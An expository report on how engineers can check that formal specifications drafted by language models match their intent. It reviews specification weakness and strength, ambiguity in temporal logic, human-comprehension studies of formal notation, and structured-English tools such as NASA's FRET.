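# Checking That an AI-Written Formal Model Says What the Engineer Meant

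## What it means for a formal model to match an engineer's intent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or design obeys a precise description of how it should behave. Engineers rely on it where faults would have serious consequences. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples a verified compiler used for Airbus's aircraft control systems and verified cryptographic code in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. The description is called a formal model and is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. The part of the model that sets out the permitted behaviours is the specification. Writing a formal model used to take an expert in logic, which kept the method rare. A large language model (an AI system that produces text) can now draft one from a few sentences of English. An engineer with no training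 in logic can therefore obtain a formal model without an expert, but cannot easily tell whether it is right.

An engineer's intent is the set of behaviours he or she would accept on reflection, whether or not they are written down. The engineer puts part of that intent into an informal statement, the requirement, and a formaliser, here usually a language model, turns the requirement into a formal model. The requirement may already fall short of the intent because, as Brun and colleagues observe, people leave out assumptions that seem self-evident and do not always know precisely what they want. The formaliser may then misread the requirement. A model is faithful if it means the same as the requirement, but a faithful model can still be wrong if the requirement does not capture the intent.

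*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Both are fair readings of the request, and only the user can say which one they meant.

### Verification and validation

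The software engineer Barry Boehm drew the usual distinction between verification and validation in a 1984 article in *IEEE Software*. In verification, developers ask whether they are building the product right, and in validation, whether they are building the right product. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits him with both questions. His longer definitions, reproduced in UC Irvine's course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), differ slightly. Verification compares the output of one phase of development with the requirements from the previous phase, and validation compares the finished software with the software requirements. Under these definitions, a product could pass validation and still disappoint whoever ordered it if the requirements were wrong.

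Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, use a stricter definition of verification, in which it always checks one description against another, such as code against a specification. Validation compares a description with people's actual needs. A machine can compare two descriptions if both are in exact languages, but it has no such access to needs. Pezzè and Young accept that validation necessarily involves human judgment, with room for misunderstanding and disagreement. Checking a formal model against a written requirement fits neither term perfectly, because it compares two descriptions but somebody has to decide what the English one means.

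A proof belongs entirely to verification. In the words of Brun and colleagues, it means "correct with respect to the specification", and its value is limited if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, came across a clear case. They gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs together with machine-checkable proofs. One specification, written for the proof checker Lean, was supposed to describe a function that sorts a list of whole numbers and removes repeats. It had two conditions:

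- a number x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result;
- the result is in ascending order.

The model's program returned the empty list for every input, and Lean correctly accepted the proof. No number is in the empty list, and no number occurs once in it, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every x and the first condition holds. The empty list is also in order because it has no elements.

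The mistake is easy to miss. The first condition excludes repeats and numbers that aren't in the input, but it doesn't require the result to include any number from the input. For the input [3, 1, 3], the intended answer is [1, 3], but the specification also allows [1], [3] and the empty list. It would allow only [1, 3] if the first condition were "x is in the result exactly when x is in the input" and a separate condition said that no number occurs twice.

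Bursuc and colleagues found more such cases when they inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand, five for each combination of language and data source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of specifications from elsewhere, even though all the programs had passed the proof checker.

### Too weak and too strong

The set I contains the behaviours that the engineer intends, and the set M contains those that the specification allows. For a function such as the sorter, a behaviour is an input paired with an output. For a machine that keeps running, it is a trace, which is the sequence of states in one possible run.

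- The specification is too weak if M contains a behaviour outside I.
- The specification is too strong if I contains a behaviour outside M.
- The specification matches the intent if M = I.

A specification can be too weak and too strong at once, because M and I may overlap without either containing the other.

A specification that is too weak can let a faulty program pass verification, while one that is too strong can reject a program that does what the engineer wanted. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both errors with a function that must return the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent. One candidate specification is too weak because it accepts any position that holds k. For k = 20 in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it lets a program answer 3, though the right answer is 1. Another is too strong because it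 doesn't allow −1, so it rejects the right answer whenever k is absent. The second error will probably be discovered because the proof for a good program fails and someone investigates, whereas the first lets the proof succeed, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

Tightening an assumption about the input loosens the specification as a whole, because a verifier checks the program only on inputs that satisfy the assumption. Another candidate in the same example assumes that the list is strictly increasing, which excludes repeated values. A verified program could then return anything on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. Agarwal and colleagues class this as a wrongful rejection of valid input, but its effect is to require less of the program. An engineer who sees an extra condition in a model should ask whether it limits what the system may do or limits the circumstances in which the system has to behave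 correctly.

Much of the literature calls these properties "sound" and "complete", but authors use the words in opposite senses. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if it admits only intended behaviours (M ⊆ I) and complete if it admits every intended behaviour (I ⊆ M). Agarwal and colleagues use the words in the same way as Dai and colleagues.

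| Error | Lahiri's word | Dai and colleagues' word |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak: allows unintended behaviour | incomplete | unsound |
| Too strong: forbids intended behaviour | unsound | incomplete |

Lahiri discusses a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which required only that every element of the result appear in both inputs and that the result have no repeats. Once again, the empty list satisfies it. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test exposed the fault. Lahiri describes the specification as sound but incomplete, while Dai and colleagues would call it complete but unsound. Pezzè and Young warned in 2008 that software engineers did not use "sound" consistently. From here on, this report instead uses "too weak" and "too strong", which name the same errors without the confusion.

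### Four readings of one sentence

A sorting function runs and stops. A controller keeps running, so its specification has to cover when things happen as well as what happens. Temporal logic is the usual language for this. In its most common form, linear temporal logic, a trace is an endless sequence of steps, and a formula is true or false at each step. Four operators do most of the work:

- G q ("always"): q holds at this step and at every later step.
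- F q ("eventually"): q holds now or at some later step.
- X q ("next"): q holds at the next step.
- q U r ("until"): r holds now or at some later step, and q holds at every step before that.

An arrow between two statements means "if the left one holds, so does the right one".

Take the requirement "when pressure exceeds the limit, the valve opens". Let p stand for "the pressure is over the limit" and v for "the valve is open". At least four formulas are reasonable translations:

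- A = G(p → v). At every step at which the pressure is over the limit, the valve is open at that same step.
- B = G(p → X v). After every step at which the pressure is over the limit, the valve is open at the next step. What it does at the step itself is left free.
- C = G(p → F v). Whenever the pressure is over the limit, the valve is open then or at some later step.
- D = G(p → X F v). Whenever the pressure is over the limit, the valve is open at some strictly later step. Being open at the moment of excess pressure does not count.

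Suppose the pressure exceeds the limit once, at step 5, and the valve is open for one step at most. The formulas then give these verdicts:

| When the valve is open | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At step 5 only | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| At step 6 only | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| At step 9 only | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Never | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

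C is the most permissive, since any trace that satisfies A, B or D also satisfies C. If the engineer meant A and the formaliser wrote C, the specification is far too weak, because F sets no deadline and a valve that opens a year later complies. The reverse mistake makes the specification too strong. Both errors occur together if the engineer meant B and the formaliser wrote A, because the specification then allows the trace in the first row of the table, which the engineer would reject, and forbids the one in the second, which the engineer wants. C and D are the hardest pair to tell apart, because they differ only on traces in which the valve is open at a step with excess pressure and never again afterwards.

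The ambiguity about valves also appears in the stock example "every request is followed by a grant". *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis et al., 2026) notes that the grant may come in the same step, in the next step or strictly later, and that each interpretation can be correct or wrong depending on what the writer meant. In the survey *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021), only 13% of 1,248 answers treated the order of events as irrelevant. Respondents often agreed on the timing in a particular sentence, but that timing varied between sentences: 84 answers favoured "during" for one conditional, 67 favoured "next state" for another, and 67 favoured "eventually" for a third. No fixed rule for translating "when" or "if" will therefore work, so a formaliser has to guess from the context or ask.

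The survey also found ambiguity about whether the condition is necessary. For some sentences, the most common answer was that the consequence should not occur without the condition. An engineer who reads the valve requirement this way expects the valve to stay shut while the pressure is normal, but A, B, C and D all allow it to be open the whole time. To rule that out under reading A, the formaliser would have to add G(v → p), which allows the valve to be open only at steps with excess pressure.

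### The exchange between the engineer and the AI system

In the basic exchange, the engineer states a requirement in English and the AI system formalises it. Since the engineer may not be able to read the formula, the system shows the model in another form, such as a paraphrase or an example run. The engineer answers, and the system revises the model. For example, if the engineer says of the third row of the table that step 9 is too late, that rules out C and D and leaves A and B. Brun and colleagues find this cycle of proposal, evaluation and revision in much of the existing work, and report that it gives better results than asking a language model for a finished specification in a single step.

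LTLGuard, Andresel and colleagues' tool, follows this pattern with small language models that a company can run on its own machines. A language model translates the engineer's requirements into temporal logic, a parser checks the grammar of each formula, and a solver (a program that decides whether formulas can be satisfied) looks for contradictions between them. If it finds any, the tool shows the engineer which requirements conflict. These checks are useful, but they cannot show which reading of a requirement the engineer meant. Each of the four valve formulas, for example, is grammatical and free of contradiction. Andresel and colleagues keep a person in the loop because there is no definite ground truth for a correct formalisation.

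People misread requirements long before computers began translating them into code. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, and treats it as a permanent feature of software engineering that AI has made much larger. One reason is that AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, so a shrinking share of it gets careful review. Another is that AI-written code looks right because it compiles and often passes a few tests, which makes its mistakes harder to spot than those in code a person wrote.

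Lahiri's argument is about code, but it seems to apply more strongly to formal models, because an engineer can run a program and watch what it does but can't do the same with a line of temporal logic. Andresel and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model, without their tool's aids, on 70 requirements with known translations. It wrote grammatical formulas 95.7% of the time and formulas with the expected meaning 68.5% of the time, so about a quarter of its answers were grammatical but meant the wrong thing. Larger models do better but still aren't dependable. On the 581 programming problems that Agarwal and colleagues assembled, the best of six models wrote a specification that passed all the tests for 77.8%, and the models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code.

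Asking the model again may not help, because it can repeat the same mistake. Dai and colleagues asked one model 30 times to specify a function that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and returns −1 if there is no such place. Five attempts were correct. Eight shared the same error, which let the function return −1 even when such a place existed, so an engineer who chose the most common answer would have been wrong.

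## How well people check formal notation by reading it

The simplest way to check a formal model is to show it to the engineer. Researchers often assume that this will work, because a formula is short and every symbol in it has a definite meaning. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) identifies 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal-logic specifications as something people can interpret. None reported an experiment in which anyone other than the paper's own authors tried to interpret the specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran one.

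### The capture-the-flag experiment

The researchers recruited 62 adults, partly from a pool of public volunteers and partly by writing to formal methods research groups. The task used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which blue agents have to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. Participants learned the rules and the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. Each specification limited the plans that blue could follow. Participants judged whether blue would win under every plan the specification allowed, choosing from three answers: valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy the specification, and invalid because some permitted plan loses.

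A specification is valid if it allows at least one plan and every plan it allows is a winning one. The task therefore tested whether people notice a specification that is too weak. It tested whether they notice one that is too strong only in the extreme case where the specification allows no plans.

The notation was signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the usual operators. G[0,20] q means that q holds at every step from 0 to 20, and F[0,30] q means that q holds at some step from 0 to 30. Take a simplified game in which blue wins by reaching the flag within 30 steps without ever coming next to a red player. A specification for it might be:

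G[0,20](blue is not next to red) and F[0,30](blue is at the flag)

Most plans that come to mind under this rule are winning ones, but it also allows blue to pass right beside a red player at step 25 and reach the flag at step 28. The correct answer is therefore "invalid".

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give about 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved them all without reading them would score 50% on average.

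Participants saw the specifications in three formats: the bare formula, a decision tree, and an English version that replaced the symbols with words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested ones. People liked the English version best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. If unfamiliar symbols had been the main obstacle, replacing them with words should have helped. The harder part seems to be working out what a set of rules permits when they all apply at once. The English version resembles structured English, a restricted English in which each sentence has one fixed translation into logic. But it keeps the formula's nesting, so the result does not show how well people would check a notation designed for readers.

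The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference either, but all of them were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were comparable to a paragraph of text at most and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

Participants tended to err by approving specifications they should have rejected. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about those that let blue lose, and by a larger margin. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding one shows that M and I overlap, but not that M lies inside I. An engineer who reads C = G(p → F v), pictures the valve opening promptly and approves the formula makes the same mistake, and a later proof is unlikely to expose it.

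Accuracy rose with familiarity with formal methods, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 participants who counted as familiar. Those 13 were very confident, and about equally so when they were right and when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen people is a small group, and Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand. Still, an engineer may learn very little from how confident such an expert is.

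### Making readers produce examples

Making readers work through some cases first might help if they approve too quickly. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people, again mostly from the general public. In their game, which was close to the simplified one above, blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. After videos, a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged whether blue would always win or could lose under each of ten specifications.

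Hurley and colleagues compared three conditions:

- A control group read each specification and answered.
- A second group had to draw runs on the grid before answering. To call a specification valid, they had to supply three winning runs that it allowed. To call it invalid, they had to supply one losing run that it allowed.
- A third group did the same, but software checked each run against the specification and rejected any that broke it.

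The control group scored 62%, the group that drew runs without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups that drew runs gained little accuracy despite spending 36 and 40 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the control group.

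The runs help explain why. Of those drawn without feedback, 34% broke the specification, although the instructions asked for runs that obeyed it. Correct answers came with obedient runs more often than incorrect answers did when the specification was valid, but less often when it was invalid. Given an invalid specification, a participant could draw three winning runs, all of them allowed, and wrongly conclude that the specification was safe. Another could reach the right answer by drawing a losing run that the specification forbade. Three allowed, winning runs show only that M and I overlap, and readers already tend to check for overlap instead of validity.

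One participant found a better approach without prompting. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged, then checked whether the rules would stop it.

The bias towards approval did not reappear. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. That weakens the case for a general bias, though this experiment had less chance of detecting one because it collected at most 550 answers, against 1,860 in the earlier experiment. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either, but only seven participants rated themselves highly on it. Worryingly for engineers, participants with more experience in science and engineering were more confident in their answers, and the correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32).

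### Why 45% and 65% are hard to compare

The second figure looks like an improvement on the first, but the two experiments differed in several ways that affect the score.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | three | two |
| Score from even guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
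| Participants | 62 | 55, with 12 left out of the scores |
| Average accuracy | 45% ± 20% | 65% ± 15% |

The number of answer options matters most. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among n options on the rest, their expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/n. An accuracy of 45% with three options gives k of about 0.18, and 65% with two options gives k = 0.30. This suggests that people knew the answer to fewer than a third of the questions in each experiment. The estimate is rough because people who lean towards approval don't guess evenly.

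Having three options also gave participants another way to be wrong. In the capture-the-flag experiment, someone who recognized a bad specification but chose the wrong reason was marked wrong, whereas in the later experiment "invalid" was enough. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who gave up on the task and four who thought aloud while they worked. Excluding those who gave up probably raised the average, though the longer formulas should have lowered it. Neither figure predicts how often a working engineer would catch a faulty specification, but Hurley and colleagues consider even 60% to 70% too low for most practical uses.

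### Judging one trace and judging them all

People do much better when they have to judge whether a single run satisfies a formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students on a university logic course and 29 researchers with experience of linear temporal logic understood its formulas. Some questions gave a formula and a trace of five states, the last of which repeats forever, and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. Of the 728 answers to these questions, the study linked 82, about 11%, to a specific misunderstanding of the logic. Among the researchers' answers, it was 4 of 116.

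These participants had training, and their formulas were simpler than those in the game experiments, so the task can't explain the whole difference. But judging one trace is easier than judging a specification. A reader can judge a trace by following the operators along its steps, whereas judging a specification requires considering every trace it allows, and it is never obvious when the reader has considered enough of them.

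Even so, Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about traces and saw signs of the pattern in their own data. Participants had more trouble recognising that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

Greenman and colleagues also had people translate between formulas and English. When people translated formulas into English, 23% of the answers from a class of 57 students were wrong, as were 24% from a later group of 11 students and 15% from the researchers. When they wrote formulas from English sentences, the error rates were 47%, 47% and 28%. Reading is therefore easier than writing, which favours having the AI system write the formulas and the engineer read them. But the researchers still got about one in seven translations into English wrong, even though the formulas were short and they already knew the logic.

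Several of the misunderstandings would lead an engineer to approve the wrong model:

- **Until.** Half of the class of 57 and nine of the later 11 students showed signs of believing that q U r can hold even if r never happens. An engineer with this belief could approve "alarm U reset" without noticing that it forbids every run in which nobody resets the alarm.
- **A missing "always".** Without G in front, a formula applies only to the first step. The formula p → v places no limit on what happens when the pressure rises at step 5, but readers often supplied the missing "always" themselves.
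- **Exactly once.** For "the red light is on in exactly one state", some researchers wrote F(red and X G not red). The formula requires a moment when the light is on and stays off ever after. It still allows the light to go on and off any number of times before that.

A verification tool won't necessarily reveal such mistakes. Greenman and colleagues note that the tool reports no violation if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

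### Evidence from the Z notation

Z is an older notation, built on set theory and logic, that describes a system by its possible states and the operations that change them. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1998) tested whether people who know Z make the same mistakes when reasoning in it that psychologists find when people reason in everyday language. Their 120 participants were academic staff, students and software professionals who averaged more than four years' experience with Z.

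One of their four experiments tested "if ... then" rules. Participants read a few lines of Z and chose the conclusion that followed. In one problem, a reactor program reports a status other than "OK" if the coolant temperature is above the maximum, and the program has just reported such a status. Nothing follows about the temperature, because the program may also report such a status for other reasons. Yet on some problems of this form, up to 45% of participants wrongly inferred the "if" part from the "then" part. They read "if" as "only if", as many practitioners do with conditional requirements written in English.

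In one experiment, participants were right 79% of the time when the rules concerned coloured shapes and 90% of the time when they concerned realistic systems. In the other three experiments, participants with abstract material did better on many of the tasks, so the results don't consistently show that engineers will do better with specifications of systems they know.

In a pilot study by Vinter and colleagues, every participant made the same error in translating one simple piece of Z into English. A second reader is likely to misread such text in the same way as the first, so a team can easily miss the error in a walk-through or peer review, and agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that the specification is right.

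Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, were more optimistic. They tested 25 students near the end of an optional university course on Z. The students correctly answered 89% of the questions about mathematical symbols, 79% of those about implications, and 66% of those about implications nested inside other implications. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that about two months of modest training is enough to understand specifications, and that the findings of Vinter and colleagues do not necessarily hold. However, Vinter's participants also scored 79% with coloured shapes. Although the tasks were different, the two teams seem to disagree more about whether this performance is good enough than about how people perform. Siu and colleagues add that all of Bollin's participants were taking a course on the subject, and that the best result came from questions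 that mainly required them to recognise symbols.

The students did worst, at 63%, on operations that the specification described only in part. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read Z as if it were a program. A variable that no instruction mentions keeps its value in a program, but a Z operation that may change the state allows an unmentioned variable to take any value. A reader with a programmer's habits will therefore think the specification is more restrictive than it is. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer advise writers to describe what each operation does in every situation, including those that seem obvious.

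### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain formulas as well as write them. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, explored whether such explanations help non-experts. They wrote a prompt that gives a model enough information to explain formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). In a classroom study, students learned LTL and then interpreted a series of formulas with and without the model's explanations. The researchers used the results to improve the prompt, then assessed the quality of the explanations it produced. Kung, Punuru and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL*, continued this work by studying how students use a model's explanations while translating formulas into English. The students in both studies were learning LTL, so they were better prepared than most engineers would be.

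A clear explanation doesn't necessarily improve understanding. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports a trial of AI-written explanations of logic programs, which are made up of logical rules. The explanations had received higher quality ratings than hand-written templates, but people who studied them did no better than people who taught themselves. Short explanations by human experts may have helped learners who were already doing well, though that finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

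Readability ratings deserve some caution, because how readable people find a specification can differ from how accurately they read it. *SpecSyn* (2026) is a tool that writes specifications for existing programs. Seventeen graduate students trained in the specification language rated how much its output helped them understand a program and how well it captured the program's purpose. They rated it about as highly as the reference specifications, but they did not have to find faults. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants preferred the English format but were no more accurate with it.

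*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) identifies evaluation by non-experts as a central challenge. It proposes short explanations that link each part of a requirement to a part of the formula, and diagrams that show the formula on a timeline. Its research questions, however, concern how accurate and consistent the language models are.

### From the laboratory to an engineer's desk

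Engineers could be better or worse at checking specifications by reading them than the participants in the game experiments were. Participants judged specifications against a simple goal that someone else had set and explained to them. An engineer's intent is usually vaguer, and real specifications are longer, which should make the job harder. But an engineer knows the system and may notice, even without any skill in logic, that a rule looks wrong.

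Training was brief in both game experiments, and Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that practice with examples might help over a semester even if it doesn't in one session. A wrong answer cost a participant only 67 cents in one experiment and two dollars in the other, and nobody's job or safety depended on it. Participants also didn't know how many of the specifications were faulty, whereas someone who works with a formaliser every day would get a sense of its error rate. No participant in any of these experiments checked a formula that an AI system had written from their own requirement. The results give good reason not to rely on reading alone, but they can't show how often reading would fail in practice.

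Siu and colleagues suggest changing what the reader has to do rather than giving up on formal specifications. One idea is to offer several specifications and ask which is right. A reader can simply approve a single formula, but choosing between G(p → v) and G(p → F v) requires working out how they differ. Another idea is to show a specification together with example runs, so that the reader can compare the rule with something concrete.

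Hurley and colleagues add that the useful examples are edge cases, in which the system obeys the specification but not the intent. Software might find candidates using signal temporal logic, which can score each run by the margin by which it satisfies a formula. Runs that score near zero only just comply, and an engineer could look at a varied set of them. Hurley and colleagues also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who are trained to look for loopholes, would check specifications better than experts in logic. Both teams leave these ideas for future experiments.

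## Writing the model in a language engineers can read

In another design, the language model writes its draft in structured English or a small special-purpose language, the engineer checks the draft, and an ordinary program with fixed rules turns it into logic, so the engineer never has to read the formula. The language model may still write the wrong sentence, but the mistake is in a form the engineer can read. Putting formulas into indented English did not make people more accurate in the capture-the-flag experiment, but a language designed for readers from the start might.

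Nancy Leveson's group at MIT encountered this problem while working on aircraft. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson report that engineers do not trust the analysis of a model unless they can check for themselves that the model matches the system they meant to design. In the group's experience, human experts also find the most significant errors and omissions in a specification, because automated tools lack domain knowledge, such as every condition under which an aircraft's elevator has to move. Yet some formal languages take an engineer three to six months to learn.

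Part of that experience came from TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. The group specified it in RSML, a language based on state machines, which describe a system by its possible states and the transitions between them. One part of the machine could broadcast an internal event that triggered a transition in another. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, these events caused most of the errors found in the specification, and reviewers interpreted them inconsistently. The group left internal events out of a later language, SpecTRM-RL.

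### Tables against logic

Zimmerman and colleagues then tested which features of such languages people can read. Their 12 participants were graduate students, half in computer science and half in aeronautics. One part of the experiment compared four ways of writing the conditions under which a flight management system changes its speed mode: plain text, propositional logic, a diagram of logic gates, and a table. In the table, each row is a condition and each column is a combination of conditions that is enough on its own. T means that the condition must be true, and an asterisk means that it doesn't matter. Part of the table for the "Economy" mode looks like this:

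| Condition | Combination 1 | Combination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The requested climb speed mode is Economy | T | T |
| The aircraft is taking off | T | * |
| The aircraft is climbing | * | T |

Nine of the 12 ranked the table most readable, and seven ranked the logic last. Their accuracy differed much less, and they generally did well with all four notations, although four people made mistakes when editing the logic, mainly with brackets. The sample was small, and the group had developed this kind of table itself, so this is only weak evidence for tables.

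The experiment also showed that people can prefer a notation they misread. All 12 participants found a specification easier to read when it grouped states inside larger states, but six misread it without noticing. Those six made no such errors with the ungrouped version. The aeronautics students were about as accurate as the computer scientists but took almost four hours instead of three. Zimmerman and colleagues concluded that knowing state machines mattered more than knowing the systems described.

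### A requirement in FRET, field by field

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is an open-source NASA program for writing requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, set out its grammar. The valve requirement could become:

*in normal mode upon pressure_over_limit the Controller shall immediately satisfy valve_open*

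- **Scope** ("in normal mode") limits the requirement to part of a run. Other options include before, after and outside a mode. Without a scope, the requirement covers the whole run.
- **Condition** ("upon pressure_over_limit") triggers the obligation.
- **Component** ("the Controller") names the part of the system that has the obligation.
- **Shall** is a fixed keyword.
- **Timing** ("immediately") has ten options, among them "eventually", "until" and "within" a number of seconds.
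- **Response** ("satisfy valve_open") is the statement that has to be true.

Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. Mavridou and colleagues added an optional probability before the timing, as in "with probability > 0.99".

The condition and timing words determine most of the logic. Let p again stand for "the pressure is over the limit" and v for "the valve is open", and leave out the scope. Suppose the pressure is over the limit from step 5 to step 8 and at no other time. The table shows what each wording means and whether it allows two possible runs:

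| Wording | Formula | Valve open at step 5 only | Valve open at step 9 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| whenever … immediately | G(p → v) | forbidden | forbidden |
| whenever … eventually | G(p → F v) | forbidden | allowed |
| upon … immediately | (p → v) and G((not p and X p) → X v) | allowed | forbidden |
| upon … eventually | (p → F v) and G((not p and X p) → X F v) | allowed | allowed |

"Whenever" applies at every step where the condition is true, so the first two rows are readings A and C from earlier. "Whenever … at the next timepoint" gives B, and none of the ten timing options gives D. "Upon" applies only when the condition becomes true. In the third formula, "not p and X p" picks out the last step before the pressure goes over the limit, and X v requires the valve to be open one step later. The separate p → v covers a run that begins with the pressure already over the limit. "Upon" allows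 the valve to close at step 6, while the pressure is still over the limit.

FRET treats "when" and "if" as synonyms for "upon", and defaults to "eventually" when no timing is given. An engineer could therefore write "when pressure_over_limit the Controller shall satisfy valve_open", which is almost the original requirement, and get the last and weakest of the four formulas in the table.

### What happened when teams used FRET

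Published requirements contain the same kind of omission. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four projects, including an aircraft engine controller. One of the controller's requirements is that, if there are sensor faults and the controller is tracking the pilot's commands, "Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)". Because the sentence has no timing, FRET requires only that the controller meet its objectives at some point, whereas a reader would probably expect it to meet them throughout.

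Writing in FRETISH makes people supply missing details. The engine project began with 14 requirements and ended with 42, after the team talked to experts at the industrial partner and studied 20 test cases. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. "Timely" became "within 30 seconds" in one sentence and "within 5 ticks" in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. FRET exposed the vague words, but an expert on the robot had to choose the numbers. Clarifying the requirements with that expert took about ten hours of discussion.

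There were only 117 different sentences, partly because some requirements repeated others. But two requirements with different meanings ended up with the same sentence. One required the robot to listen for the user while giving audio feedback, and the other required it to stop the feedback when the user speaks. The shared sentence covered only stopping. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a valid FRETISH sentence is not evidence that anyone has confirmed its meaning.

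Some requirements are difficult or impossible to write in FRET. Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements, most of which involved probabilities, and could express 334 of them. They could not express a requirement about a queue becoming full "between 0.5 and 2 time units" from now, because FRET's time limits have to start at zero. FRET also has no direct way to write "for every" or "there exists" over a set of objects, so Farrell and colleagues had to use extra variables in seven requirements for an inspection rover.

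An aerospace partner supplied 21 of the 391 requirements, and all of them could be written in FRETISH. Confirming that the sentences matched the partner's meaning took about 30 hours of discussion, even though the partner had expertise in formal logic. The partner thought FRET would let typical engineers use the method after a short learning period, but said that conditions and modes are not intuitive to novices. FRET's written descriptions and simulator helped with these.

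People wrote the sentences in these projects, but a language model can also write them, as in the tool ARTEMIS. Mavridou and colleagues report that in one of their projects, translating English into FRETISH first and then into temporal logic was significantly more accurate than translating English directly into temporal logic.

### Checking the translating program

An engineer who approves a FRETISH sentence relies on FRET to translate it into the right formula. Mavridou and colleagues proved that their translation always finishes and produces a grammatical formula, but the proof does not cover what the formula means.

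Tests of FRET's formulas covered all 560 supported combinations of fields. One program generated more than 7,000 small random models of systems, with a probability on each transition. A second program used the definitions of the fields to work out whether each model should satisfy the requirement. PRISM, an existing verification tool, then evaluated FRET's formula on the same model, and any disagreement between the two results pointed to a mistake.

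The tests exposed an error in the formula for requirements limited to a mode. The formula applied the requirement only if the mode eventually ended, so the valve's controller could have stayed in normal mode forever, ignored the pressure, and still satisfied the formula. The faulty and corrected versions looked much alike, and Mavridou and colleagues, who are experienced in formal logic, say a person could easily have missed the difference. The tests are not exhaustive, and they compare the formula with FRET's definitions, which an engineer may not know.

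### Languages for AI-written models

Three recent systems have languages meant for a language model to write and a person to check.

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) uses an extension of the specification language in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The language model writes a short top-level rule out of named parts and then defines each part separately. In one puzzle, the task is to decide whether a single bomb, which destroys every wall in its row and column, can clear a grid. If the answer is yes, the top-level rule requires the chosen cell to satisfy "ValidPos" and "WipesAll". Lee and Heo say that users can easily check such specifications, but they tested the specifications on examples and did not test whether readers could check them.

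Descriptive names can also hide mistakes. In the puzzle, rows and columns are numbered from 1. Lee and Heo describe a faulty definition of "ValidPos" that numbers them from 0, but the top-level rule looks exactly the same. Expecto would catch this error with a solver if the user had supplied an example, but an engineer who read only the top-level rule would miss it.

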